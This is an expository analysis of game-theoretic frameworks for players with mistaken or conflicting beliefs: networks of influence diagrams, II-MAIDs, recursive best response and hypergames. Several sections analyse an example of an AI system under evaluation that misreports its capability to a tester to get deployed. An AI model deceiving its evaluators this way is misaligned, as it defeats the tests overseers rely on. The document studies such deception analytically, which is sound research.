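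Gal and Pfeffer argue that a network without self-modelling loops never produces a cycle when converted to a MAID, but their proof assumes that all the blocks fit a single order of moves. It numbers the nodes of each block so that arrows run from lower numbers to higher ones, then compares numbers across blocks. Mistaken players' beliefs need not fit a single order. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors Alice expects to see Bob's throw before she chooses, Bob expects to see hers, and each knows what the other expects. Alice's rectangle then has an arrow from her oval for Bob's throw, which depends on Bob's rectangle, which has an arrow from his oval for Alice's throw, which depends on Alice's rectangle. Two people could hold these beliefs, though at least one of them would be wrong, and the conversion gives them no valid MAID. The theorem does hold for networks whose blocks fit a single order.

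A smaller drawback of the copying in step 1 is that each block gets its own copy of the node for which team is ahead, and no arrow connects the copies. The Alice whom Bob imagines in block S can therefore see a different team ahead than he does. This doesn't affect the example, since she steals in S whatever the score, but it would matter if her choice depended on something that both managers could see.

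### What players should do and what they do

An equilibrium of a network contains two strategies for each decision in each block. The *best response* strategy is what the player should do, given her beliefs, and comes from her rectangle in the converted diagram. The *actually played* strategy is what she will do, and comes from her own oval. The two can differ only when the Mod node for her own decision gives some probability to another block, meaning she is not sure that she will decide by the block she is in. They also depend on each other, because each player's best response takes into account what the others will actually play, including any departures from their own best responses.

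Suppose there are two pitches, and Bob expects that on the second he will give in to the experts and pitch out with probability 0.3. When Alice's team is ahead, she never steals, so Bob's best response on the second pitch is never to pitch out. In his actually played strategy, he pitches out with probability 0.3, which lowers his expected utility by 0.3 × 10 = 3. Pitching out on the first pitch would lower it by another 10, plus 0.3 × 20 = 6 because a pitch-out on the second pitch would then be 20 worse for him.

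If Bob's best response is to pitch out with probability *q*, he actually pitches out with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*. The printed solution gives 0.2 for the best response and 0.58 for actual play, but these figures are inconsistent, since a best response of 0.2 gives 0.44 for actual play.

A Mod node for a player's own decision can also depend on what she did earlier. The paper's example is a toothpaste company that first decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase supply. Sales will be high with probability 0.7 after an advertisement and 0.5 without one. But the executives know that if they advertise, they will become overconfident and decide about supply as if the probability were 0.9. The Mod node for the supply decision therefore points to a block with biased beliefs if the company has advertised, and to the top-level block otherwise.

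With the printed payoffs, the bias does no damage. After an advertisement, extra supply earns 70 if sales are high and −70 if they are low. At the true odds, that is 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28, compared with 23 for leaving supply alone, so overconfidence pushes the company towards the right choice. Changing the −70 to −140 restores the conclusion that Gal and Pfeffer draw:

| | Increase supply | Leave supply alone |
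|---|---|---|
| **Advertise, true odds** | 7 | 23 |
| **Advertise, biased odds** | 49 | 41 |
| **Do not advertise** | 10 | 15 |

A company free of bias would advertise, leave supply alone and earn 23. A company that did not foresee its bias would advertise, increase supply and earn 7. Executives who foresee it do not advertise and earn 15.

The distinction between the two strategies lets players plan around mistakes, their own as well as other people's. A modeller can represent any mistake by adding a block in which the player does the wrong thing, but has to learn from another source which mistakes people tend to make and how often.

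### Conflicting beliefs and the common prior

Blocks can also model the world differently. Suppose the runner in the baseball game may be slow, with the odds given earlier, or fast, in which case he is out with probability 0.4 after a pitch-out and 0.2 otherwise. With a fast runner and a lead, Alice earns 42 by stealing against a pitch-out and 72 by stealing without one, so she should always steal. Bob is sure the runner is slow, but he thinks with probability 0.8 that Alice believes the runner is fast.

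The network has two blocks with the same diagram. The runner is slow in the top-level block and fast in block L. In the top-level block, Mod[Bob, Steal] assigns probability 0.8 to L, so Bob expects a steal with probability 0.8. His expected payoff is 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 if he pitches out and 3.2 if he does not. He should therefore pitch out, although the paper reports that he does not.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the top-level block represents. Gal and Pfeffer introduce it as Bob's model, then conclude from it that Alice knows the runner is slow. That conclusion follows only if the block is also the objective game. In that case, Alice does not steal and Bob loses 10. The notation permits both readings. Unlike Halpern and Rêgo's collections of games, a network does not have to include a modeller's view of what is really going on.

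Two sources disagree about whether a network of influence diagrams (NID) needs a common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues say that NIDs build belief hierarchies by assuming a common prior over types, and they present dropping this assumption as an advance of their own formalism. Gal and Pfeffer say that they relax the assumption, and they introduce the runner example to show how.

In the example, Bob is sure that the runner is slow, and gives probability 0.8 to Alice being sure that the runner is fast. So he gives probability 0.8 to Alice being certain of something false. He could not believe this under a common prior that gave his own state of mind positive probability, but the network can still represent both managers. The Bayesian games that Gal and Pfeffer compare with networks do not require a common prior either, because they specify each player's beliefs separately.

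The conversion produces a single diagram that can describe conflicting expectations about one event, because Alice and Bob have separate nodes for whether the runner is out. The confusion may arise because the diagram has one set of probability tables, which looks like a prior that everyone shares.

Another way to give disagreeing players a common prior, which Gal and Pfeffer credit to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*, is to move the disagreement from the beliefs to the payoffs. Suppose a child assigns probability 0.9 to the father being indulgent and 0.1 to his being competitive. The modeller can change both probabilities to 0.5, multiply all the child's payoffs against the indulgent father by 1.8, and multiply those against the competitive father by 0.2. Every choice keeps its expected payoff, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the new game describes a child who is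 unsure about the father and cares nine times as much about winning against an indulgent father as against a competitive one. Networks of influence diagrams avoid this by leaving the beliefs as they are.

In equilibrium, players in a network agree on how someone using a given model would behave, even if they disagree about which model another player is using. If Alice and Bob both attribute block L to a third manager, they expect the same behaviour from him.

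### A chain of second guesses

The paper's most ambitious network plays rock-paper-scissors. It starts with a *predictor*, a program that uses the past throws to give probabilities for Alice's next one. For example, it might give rock the highest probability.

In the simplest model of Alice, the block Automaton, she throws whatever the predictor indicates, which is rock. In block B1, Bob believes Alice is using Automaton, so his best response is paper. In block A1, Alice believes Bob is using B1, so her best response is scissors. In block B2, Bob believes Alice is using A1, so he throws rock. In block A2, Alice believes Bob is using B2, so she throws paper.

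One more round of the same reasoning would give scissors for Bob and rock for Alice, which is what she throws in Automaton. Three models of Alice therefore cover all her possible throws, and the chain can stop at A2. In the top-level block, Bob is unsure which of the three she is using. If he gives Automaton probability 0.5, A1 0.3 and A2 0.2, he expects rock, scissors and paper with those probabilities:

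| Bob's throw | Wins against | Loses to | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | rock, 0.5 | scissors, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rock | scissors, 0.3 | paper, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | paper, 0.2 | rock, 0.5 | −0.3 |

He throws paper. If he gave A1 most of the probability instead, he would throw rock.

Bob has to learn these probabilities during the match, because he never sees which block Alice is using. Gal and Pfeffer used a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating probabilities when some of the variables are hidden. It starts from random values and revises them after each round according to how well each model accounts for the latest throw. Suppose the predictor had given rock 0.6, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1. Paper is still the best response, so the rest of the chain stays the same. If Alice now throws scissors, an Alice using Automaton would have done so with probability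 0.1, an Alice using A1 with certainty, and an Alice using A2 never. If Bob's estimates for the three models were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that she was using A1 on that throw is 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 6/7, so his estimates for the next round shift towards A1.

The agent's opponents were the top ten programs from the first international competition for automatic rock-paper-scissors players, all of which tried to learn patterns in their opponents' play. Programs that played the equilibrium strategy had finished in the middle of the competition because they broke even with everybody. The winner, Iocaine Powder, used several levels of second-guessing, and the chain of blocks is modelled on it. The network agent played 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten programs and won every match. Its largest margins came against programs that predicted a single next throw from past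 play and did not account for opponents that might be modelling them.

Gal and Pfeffer handicapped the opponents in these trials. The version of Iocaine Powder that won the competition could limit its losses by switching to the equilibrium strategy when it fell behind. They disabled this feature because they could not otherwise test whether their agent had learned how Iocaine Powder reasoned. They also limited the other programs' memory to the last 100 rounds, although those programs were not designed for such a limit. Their own agent used only the last four rounds, but they had designed it to do so.

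Gal and Pfeffer conclude that the agent worked out its opponents' level of reasoning, but its wins are weak evidence for this. Someone who follows the predictor and someone six steps ahead of it throw the same thing, so the network can at most identify which third of the cycle an opponent is in. They report no matches for an agent with the predictor but without A1 and A2, so it is unclear how much of the success came from second-guessing rather than good predictions. Their stated aim was only to show that reasoning explicitly about mental models can make a difference. The trial supports this for opponents who look for patterns themselves and have no safe strategy to fall back on.

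### Size compared with Bayesian games

Gal and Pfeffer prove that every Bayesian game has an equivalent network whose size grows only in proportion to that of the game. Their construction makes one block for each type, so the family game becomes four blocks. The trusting child's block has a rectangle for the child's throw and an oval for the father's type, which gives the indulgent father probability 3/4. The Mod node for the father's throw depends on that oval and points to the block for that type of father. The fathers' blocks point back to the children's in the same way, so the network contains cycles. The child's block also needs a rectangle for the father, since he makes a decision there. It has a dummy payoff that makes one throw best, and the result is unused. The equilibrium strategies of the blocks are then exactly those of the types.

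The opposite conversion, from a network to a Bayesian game, can produce a much larger representation. Gal and Pfeffer turn the network into a single MAID, the MAID into a tree, and the tree into a table of complete strategies, which is a Bayesian game with one type for each player. The tree may be exponentially large in the number of things a player observes, and the table may be exponentially large in the size of the tree. Gal and Pfeffer call this a brute-force method and say that more compact conversions may exist.

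Networks of influence diagrams can also require a modeller to write down less than a Bayesian game does. Suppose ten players have two types and two actions each. A fully written-out Bayesian game lists each player's payoff for every combination of ten types and ten actions, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries per player. If a player's payoff depends only on her own type and action and those of two neighbours, the diamond representing her payoff has six parents and needs only 2⁶ = 64 entries. This saving comes from the influence diagrams, and a Bayesian game with tables written in the same compact way would share it. Gal and Pfeffer limit their claim to Bayesian games with explicit tables. The saving disappears when every player's payoff depends on all the types and actions.

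They also object that types mix different things. In poker, a player's type includes both the cards she holds and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. A network keeps these apart, with the cards as nodes she observes and the opinion as a choice of block. The same applies to the baseball managers. A Bayesian game could include an Alice who gains from stealing, but its payoff table would already average over the runner's chances, so a reader could not tell whether she thinks the runner is fast or simply cares less about losing him.

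## Belief graphs and incomplete-information influence diagrams

A network of influence diagrams can represent a Bayesian game by giving each type its own block. In 2010 Avi Pfeffer, who co-invented those networks, and Dimitrios Antos published a simpler structure for Bayesian games without a common prior. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) describes it as a set of blocks, each containing a model of the world and a set of beliefs. In the *belief graph*, arrows between blocks show how one block depends on another through those beliefs.

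Foxabbott and colleagues' example of testing an AI system needs two blocks. In the block Honesty, the test is for honesty and the tester can see how capable the system is. In the block Capability, the test is for dangerous capabilities and the tester learns about them only from the system's report. The tester's arrow from Honesty leads back to Honesty because she is sure that this block is the true one. The system's arrow from Honesty leads to Capability because the system believes that Capability is the true one. Both players' arrows from Capability lead back to Capability.

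The arrows show how much each player must know about the other's beliefs. To predict the system's report, the tester needs to know how the system sees the test, so she needs both blocks. The system can make its decision using Capability alone, without knowing that Honesty exists. In general, a player needs only the blocks she can reach by following arrows from her own beliefs. The graph may be fully or sparsely connected, depending on whether the players have a common prior. In the family game, each type of child gives positive probability to both types of father and vice versa, so every player needs all four types.

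Knowing which blocks matter does not make an equilibrium easy to compute. Antos and Pfeffer add that a game may have many equilibria with no principled way to choose among them, and that infinite belief hierarchies make the calculation very demanding when there is no common prior. They propose looking instead for *reasoning patterns*, an idea Pfeffer and Gal introduced in 2007. These patterns are the four reasons a player can have to care which action she takes. The action may affect her payoff directly. It may change what another player has reason to do (manipulation), convey her knowledge to another player (signalling), or determine whether another player finds something out (revealing or denying). If none of the four applies, the choice makes no difference to her payoff.

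In the AI test, the tester and the system disagree about the pattern. In Capability, the pattern is signalling, because the system's report carries information about something the tester cannot see. In Honesty, she already knows the capability, and the pattern is manipulation, because a lie in the report makes her worse off if she deploys the system. Antos and Pfeffer's example is an intelligence agency that contains either no traitors or exactly two. An honest member can work out which pairs of colleagues could signal, manipulate or conceal, and so which pairs to fear most. This requires neither the equilibria nor the exact payoffs, but it identifies only who has a motive and an opportunity, not what they will do.

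### Influence diagrams with beliefs attached

Foxabbott and colleagues keep the two blocks but build a complete game from them, which they call an *incomplete-information MAID*, or II-MAID. It consists of a set of players, a set of *subjective MAIDs*, and one member of that set that serves as the *objective model*. Each subjective MAID contains an ordinary influence diagram and, for each player, a probability distribution over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. The AI test has two:

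- Honesty: the diagram of the honesty test. The tester gives Honesty probability 1, and the system gives Capability probability 1.
- Capability: the diagram of the capability test. Both players give Capability probability 1.

Honesty is the objective model. Because both players' beliefs in Capability point back to Capability, two entries are enough for an infinite belief hierarchy.

The beliefs must satisfy a *coherence condition*. If P_i^S stands for player *i*'s beliefs in subjective MAID S, then

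P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1

This condition means that a player gives positive probability only to situations in which she has the beliefs she actually has. The system meets it because it is sure of Capability in both entries. If it were sure of Capability in Honesty but sure of Honesty in Capability, then in Honesty it would be certain of Capability and also certain that it was certain of Honesty.

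Networks of influence diagrams put beliefs inside the diagrams, in Mod nodes, and convert everything into one large diagram, whereas II-MAIDs keep beliefs outside the diagrams and so have no single graph of the whole game. II-MAIDs also have no direct counterpart to the Mod node for a player's own decision, the kind of node that let the toothpaste executives foresee their own overconfidence. However, an II-MAID always includes the modeller's view, which a network may leave out.

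*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) is a guide for practitioners who want to combine game theory with causal diagrams. It defines Bayesian games with a common prior. It also describes games in which players have private beliefs about the causal diagram itself, but notes that beliefs about other players' beliefs make this more complicated.

### The evaluation game

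In both diagrams, the system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system sees its capability and reports either "low" or "high". The tester then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The tester gets 0 for not deploying. In Honesty, she gets 1 for deploying a system that told the truth and −5 for deploying one that lied. In Capability, she gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability.

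Suppose the system always reports low. In Capability, the report then carries no information, and the tester expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying. This is better than 0, so she deploys, and the system expects a payoff of 1. If the system told the truth, she would refuse whenever it reported high, and it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The actual tester compares the report with the capability she sees. If the system always reports low, she deploys it with probability 0.9, so the system earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and she earns 0.9. If it told the truth, she would always deploy it and both would earn 1.

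| System's policy | Payoff the system expects | Payoff the system gets | Payoff the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report low | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Report truthfully | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The system's mistake reverses its ranking of the two policies. The whole loss comes from the one case in ten where its capability is high.

There can be no common prior here, because it would give the actual situation, Honesty, probability zero. Foxabbott and colleagues add that the tester would then have to give Honesty probability zero too, but this doesn't follow from the condition they print, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event with prior probability zero.

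### One policy for several games

The system thinks it is in one game and acts in another, so its policy has to cover both. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore define an information set by what a player observes and which actions are available, regardless of the diagram. In both diagrams, the system sees "low" or "high" and then chooses a report, so it has two information sets and must behave the same way in both games. The tester has four in Honesty, one for each combination of capability and report, and two in Capability, one for each report. Her policy covers all six, although she is certain that she will never reach the two in Capability.

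Foxabbott and colleagues relate II-MAIDs to an older framework from Maschler, Solan and Zamir's *Games with incomplete information*, where each state of the world comes with a game and a belief for each player, and the players need not share a prior. They adapt this framework so that each game is a tree, and convert an II-MAID by turning every diagram into an equivalent tree and copying the beliefs unchanged. They prove that conversion in either direction preserves each player's expected payoffs according to her own beliefs. Nash equilibria therefore carry over, and at least one exists in finite games where no player forgets anything. For larger games, Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that an equilibrium exists under a restriction on beliefs that they call absolute continuity.

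The printed theorem has a gap. In the tree version, an information set includes the player's beliefs, while in an II-MAID it does not. This matters when a player observes the same things in two diagrams but has different beliefs in them. Suppose the system knows that the tester can see its capability, and is wrong only about what she wants. The tester then has the same four information sets in both diagrams, so one rule must cover both the real tester and the one the system imagines. In one equilibrium, she deploys whenever the report is true, and the system responds to her rule by telling the truth. But the imagined tester would refuse any highly capable system, whatever it reported, so the system predicts the real tester correctly without having any reason to. Adding beliefs to the information sets of an II-MAID would solve the problem. The original example avoids it because the tester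 sees more in Honesty than in Capability.

### What Nash equilibrium leaves open

In a Nash equilibrium of an II-MAID, each player's policy maximises her expected payoff under her own beliefs, given the other players' policies. Foxabbott and colleagues object that this definition does not require her to expect the others to behave rationally.

The tester is certain of Honesty, so only her four information sets in Honesty affect her expected payoff. A best response can specify anything at her other two information sets, including a coin toss. The system is certain of Capability, so it considers only those two. If she tosses a coin at both, the system expects 0 whatever it reports, so every policy is a best response, including always reporting low, telling the truth and always lying. Nash equilibrium therefore rules out none of the system's possible reports.

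In the equilibrium, the tester tosses a coin, but the system has no reason to expect this. It thinks she also believes in Capability, and a tester with that belief would expect 0.4 from deploying and 0.2 from tossing a coin against a system that always reports low.

This objection is convincing, but Bayesian equilibrium is a milder remedy than a new solution concept. It requires a best response from every type, so the imagined tester would have to play well in Capability. Foxabbott and colleagues define this equilibrium for their trees but say that it does not carry over to II-MAIDs, because it applies at the stage before anyone learns their type. Yet their stated condition refers only to players' beliefs in each state, so a modeller could impose it on every subjective MAID without assuming an earlier stage.

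In the evaluation game, this would exclude truthful reporting. If the reports were truthful, the imagined tester would deploy on "low" and refuse on "high", and a highly capable system would gain by switching to "low". It would still allow a system that always reports "high" to an imagined tester who deploys only on "high". In the system's model, a report has no direct effect on payoffs and no fixed meaning, so either word could be the one on which the tester deploys. Against the real tester, always reporting "high" would earn the system 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

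### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues cut off the belief hierarchy at a finite depth to get a single prediction. A depth-0 subjective MAID fixes the policies of all players except one, who then faces a single-agent decision problem. A depth-1 subjective MAID contains beliefs about depth-0 ones, and so on.

The modeller solves the hierarchy from the bottom up. For each player whose beliefs concern only depth-0 diagrams, the modeller finds the policy that maximises that player's expected payoff. If the player has several decisions, the modeller solves the last one, treats it as a chance node, and works backwards. The modeller then replaces the player's beliefs in the diagram above with the resulting policy, which removes one layer from the hierarchy. This repeats until every player in the objective model has a policy.

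For the evaluation game, they use a depth of 3, and assume that the system thinks the tester expects truthful reports:

1. The imagined tester earns 1 by deploying a system that reports low and loses 5 by deploying one that reports high. She deploys only on "low".
2. The system expects this, so it reports low whatever its capability.
3. The real tester knows how the system is reasoning and expects "low". She can see the true capability, and deploys only if the report matches it.

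This gives the outcome in the table, with 0.8 for the system and 0.9 for the tester.

The answer depends on the assumption at the bottom. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that truthful reporting may be the default expectation, which is plausible, but the method itself gives no reason to prefer it. Other assumptions lead elsewhere:

| Reports the imagined tester expects | She deploys on | What the system then reports | Payoff the system gets |
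|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | "low" | always "low" | 0.8 |
| Always false | "high" | always "high" | −0.8 |
| Random | either report | anything | between −1 and 1 |

If the reports are random, she learns nothing from them and expects 0.4 from deploying in either case. The system is then indifferent, so the method does not determine what it will do.

The answer can also depend on the depth of the belief hierarchy. With the original numbers, an imagined tester who expected the system to report "low" every time would still deploy on "low", with an expected payoff of 0.4. If high capability had probability 0.3, her expected payoff would be 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 and she would refuse. In that case, a system that stopped at depth 3 would be certain that reporting low led to deployment, while one that reasoned two layers further would see no advantage in reporting low. *Mirage equilibria*, which József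 Sákovics proposed in 2001, use a relative limit, in which each player assumes the others' belief hierarchies are one layer shorter than her own, but the modeller still has to decide how many layers at least one player has.

Foxabbott and colleagues claim that their solution is guaranteed to respect common knowledge of rationality. The solution does make every player respond optimally to her beliefs at each layer where she has any. But in the example, the system thinks that the tester doesn't regard it as maximising anything, so the players' rationality is not common knowledge. The depth-3 version also changes the example, because in the original II-MAID the system believed that Capability was common knowledge.

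The method needs one more assumption, called *open-mindedness*. For every combination of observations and available actions a player could face, she must give positive probability to a subjective MAID in which that combination can arise. Otherwise she would have no model from which to calculate a best response. The system satisfies this assumption, since it sees its capability and chooses a report in Capability just as it does in Honesty. It would violate the assumption if the tester first told it that she could already see its capability, because nobody sends such a message in Capability. If the system had given Honesty even a tiny probability, the message would have convinced it that Honesty was true, and it would have told the truth.

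Open-mindedness is not quite sufficient, because an observation can be possible in a diagram and still have probability zero under the policies assumed there. If the imagined tester is sure that the system always reports low, the formula for her best response to "high" is undefined, because it conditions on an event she thinks cannot happen. Players who are unaware of part of the game violate open-mindedness itself. The visitor who has never heard of the well could use this method to choose her opening throw, but not to choose her next throw after her opponent had thrown a well.

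## Hypergames: conflicts in which each side plays a different game

Bayesian games and networks of influence diagrams ask the modeller for probabilities, such as how likely the child thinks it is that the father is indulgent. Peter Bennett, who coined the word *hypergame* in 1977, thought this was the wrong way to describe real conflicts. According to Brumley (2003), in *HYPANT*, a thesis about a program for analysing hypergames, Bennett objected that the parties to a real conflict don't use probabilities to work out each other's preferences. (Sasaki and Kijima have since rewritten Bennett's hypergames as Bayesian games.)

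In a hypergame, each player has a subjective game, which may differ from the others' in its players, actions or preferences. The preferences are usually rankings of outcomes, since few people could assign a numerical value to an outcome such as losing an army. In the simplest case, the analyst solves each subjective game separately, keeps only the choice of the player who holds that view of the game, and combines these choices to find the outcome.

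### The fall of France

Bennett and Malcolm Dando published the best-known example in 1979, a study of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The French expected Germany to attack either the Maginot Line, their fortifications in the south, or the north, through Belgium. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, they gave the lowest defensive priority to the approaches from the Ardennes forest, which lay between the two, because they regarded the forest as "impenetrable". The Allies had 151 divisions and Germany had 135, so numbers alone don't explain the defeat.

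*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs the two sides' games from the 1979 study. In each cell of the table, Germany's ranking comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so 4 is better than 2 but not twice as good.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
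| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French subjective game has only the four cells at the top left, where Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does. France therefore expects an attack there and reinforces the north. These two choices form the game's only equilibrium. In Brumley's account, Bennett and Dando concluded that the French plan was faultless in game-theoretic terms, because it covered every attack the French thought possible.

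Germany sees the whole table and knows what France will do. Its best response to reinforcements in the north is to attack through the Ardennes, which gives Germany its best outcome and France its worst. Bennett calls an outcome that is missing from a player's own game a *strategic surprise*.

The attack made sense only because France did not expect it. If both sides had seen the whole table and Germany had chosen the Ardennes with any positive probability, France's only best response would have been to counter-attack there, and Germany would then have done better in the north. The objective game therefore has no equilibrium in which Germany attacks through the Ardennes.

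Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel analysed the same campaign and reached a slightly different result, which Brumley's program reproduced. Their analysis has two equilibria. Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both, but France moves north in one and defends the Maginot Line in the other.

Historians also disagree about what France got wrong. The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a review of May's book about the campaign, reports his view that the Allies' main error was to misunderstand German intentions. This supports Bennett and Dando's emphasis on misperception, but misjudging what an enemy wants is different from missing one of his options. The French had also considered an attack through the Ardennes and dismissed it. Harsanyi's approach would keep that attack in the French game and give Germany a very low payoff for it. The hypergame deletes it, as it would delete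 an attack that no French general had imagined.

### Levels of perception

In 1988 Wang, Hipel and Fraser sorted hypergames into levels according to what the players know about each other's games:

- Level 0: everyone plays the same game, so it is an ordinary game.
- Level 1: the players have different games, and none of them realises it.
- Level 2: at least one player knows that the games differ.
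- Level 3: at least one player knows that another player knows this.

A first-level hypergame is the set {G₁, …, Gₙ}, where Gᵢ is player *i*'s game. In a second-level hypergame, each player *i* has a first-level hypergame {Gᵢ₁, …, Gᵢₙ}, where Gᵢⱼ is the game that *i* thinks *j* is playing. In a third-level hypergame, each player has a second-level hypergame. A hypergame with *n* players and level L contains up to nᴸ games, so with two players the first three levels contain up to two, four and eight games.

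The France example belongs to level 2, because only Germany knew that the games differed. Fraser and Hipel modelled the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 as a level 3 hypergame. The Allies could land in Normandy or at Calais, and Germany could defend one or the other. The Allies believed they had persuaded Germany that Normandy was a feint. Germany believed that the Allies would land at Calais, and that they expected Germany to defend Normandy. In the Allies' hypergame, they land in Normandy while Germany defends Calais. In Germany's hypergame, the Allies land at Calais and Germany defends it. Combining each side's choice in its own hypergame gives the historical outcome, which only the Allies had predicted.

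Harsanyi's types produce belief hierarchies that never end, while a hypergame stops at its top level. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, stop at level 3, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason more deeply. They also distinguish three ways in which a player can get part of a game wrong:

- *Under-perception* leaves out something that is there, as France did with the Ardennes.
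- *Over-perception* adds something that is not there, as when a player guards against the well in a game that does not allow it.
- *Misperception* covers the remaining errors, such as a child's belief that a father who wants to lose is trying to win.

### Rock-paper-scissors without scissors

Trencsenyi and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 2 does not know that scissors exist. Player 1 knows all three throws. They list preferences for player 2 that put every tie above every win, which would make it a different game. With the usual payoffs, her subjective game is the full table without scissors:

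| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Paper earns her 1 against rock and 0 against paper, while rock would earn her 0 and −1 respectively. Paper is strictly better whatever player 1 does, so she throws it and expects him to do the same.

At level 1, player 1 does not know about player 2's mistake. He plays the equilibrium of the full game, which averages 0 against any opponent, so her mistake does not lower her average payoff. At level 2, he knows which game she is playing, so he throws scissors and earns 1.

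He gains more from her ignorance of scissors than he would if she were merely unable to throw them. Suppose she knew about scissors but had hurt her hand and could not make the sign, and he knew this. She would have to guard against scissors by throwing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. He would throw paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and earn 1/3 on average, compared with 1 when she does not know about scissors.

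### Strong and weak equilibria

Trencsenyi defines two kinds of equilibrium for hypergames. A *strong hypergame equilibrium* is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium of every player's subjective game. A *weak hypergame equilibrium* only requires each player's strategy to be part of some Nash equilibrium of that player's subjective game. The names are not standard. Trencsenyi and colleagues call the strong kind a "hypergame Nash equilibrium", while Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in their review *Hypergame Theory*, call the weak kind a "hyper-Nash equilibrium".

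The scissors example has no strong equilibrium because the two players' games have no equilibrium in common. The only equilibrium of player 1's game is for both players to throw each option equally often, and the only equilibrium of player 2's game is for both to throw paper. More generally, a strong equilibrium cannot involve an action that is missing from some player's game. It therefore excludes strategic surprises such as the attack through the Ardennes, which Bennett and Dando wanted to explain.

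The example does have a weak equilibrium at level 1, in which player 1 uses each throw equally often and player 2 throws paper. Kovach and colleagues report that every hypergame with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players can randomise. By Nash's theorem, each player's subjective game has an equilibrium, and taking each player's own strategy from their game's equilibrium gives a weak equilibrium of the hypergame.

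The weak definition can allow too many outcomes even when both players know the correct payoffs, as in the game where Ann and Bob each yield or push. In one equilibrium Ann pushes and Bob yields, and in another Ann yields and Bob pushes. Each player therefore has an equilibrium in which they yield and one in which they push, so all four outcomes are weak equilibria, including the one in which both push and get nothing. The weak definition gives a definite prediction when each subjective game has only one equilibrium, as in the scissors example at level 1. When a subjective game has more than one, the definition doesn't specify how to match one player's choice to the other's.

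### Hypergame normal form

Vane and Lehner proposed a different kind of hypergame in 2000, originally for military planning. Their *hypergame normal form* takes one player's side and extends the ordinary payoff table with that player's beliefs about how the opponent is choosing. Each belief consists of a strategy the opponent may be using and a probability that the opponent is using it. Trencsenyi and colleagues give an example for the row player in rock-paper-scissors:

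| The opponent | Probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not use scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| throws as people do in online games | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| plays the equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Weighted average** | | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.165 |

Against the weighted average, paper earns 0.415 − 0.165 = 0.25, scissors earns almost 0 and rock loses about 0.25, so a player who trusts these beliefs should throw paper.

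Vane added a safeguard against an opponent who sees this coming. Let *g* be the probability that the row player gives to being outguessed. The *hypergame expected utility* of a strategy is then

(1 − *g*) × (expected payoff under the beliefs) + *g* × (worst-case expected payoff)

Paper's worst payoff is −1, so its hypergame expected utility is 0.25(1 − *g*) − *g*, where *g* is the player's fear of being outguessed. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often guarantees an expected payoff of 0. Paper is therefore better only if *g* is below 0.2, and a player with a higher *g* should return to the equilibrium strategy.

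The recommendation depends on the strategy written into each row. An opponent who doesn't know about scissors always throws paper, as the previous example showed, rather than splitting her throws evenly between rock and paper. Changing the first row to match raises the average for paper to 0.67 and lowers the average for rock to 0.165. Scissors then earns about 0.5 and remains better than the equilibrium strategy until *g* reaches about a third.

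Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors agent needed similar probabilities. Their network represents the reasoning behind each model of the opponent, whereas the normal form records only the resulting strategy. Both approaches need a way to estimate the probabilities. Kovach and colleagues describe House and Cybenko's simulation of a cyber-attack, in which the attacker took 3,000 to 5,000 rounds to learn, to within 5%, how often the defender used each strategy. A general planning a single campaign cannot learn the probabilities through repeated play.

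### Where researchers use hypergames

The early studies used hypergames to explain past or hypothetical conflicts. Trencsenyi and colleagues looked for newer work in which hypergames guide the choices of an agent, such as a robot or a simulated network defender. Their revised survey starts from 380 search results, as of April 2026, and keeps 49 studies. They excluded 202 results that mentioned hypergames without really using them, and 74 in which only an outside analyst used the hypergame.

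Cybersecurity is the most common field among the 49 papers. Much of that work is about deception, such as where to place decoy computers that an attacker will mistake for real ones. The other papers cover general game theory, robotics, social simulation and communications, and one is about games where players have hidden roles. Two pairs of recurring co-authors account for nearly a third of the papers, so hypergame research is narrower than this range of topics suggests.

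Thirty-six studies use hypergames with levels, eleven use the normal form and two combine both. All those that use the normal form, alone or in combination, are about cybersecurity. Thirty-three studies model repeated interactions, whereas the early studies modelled single decisions.

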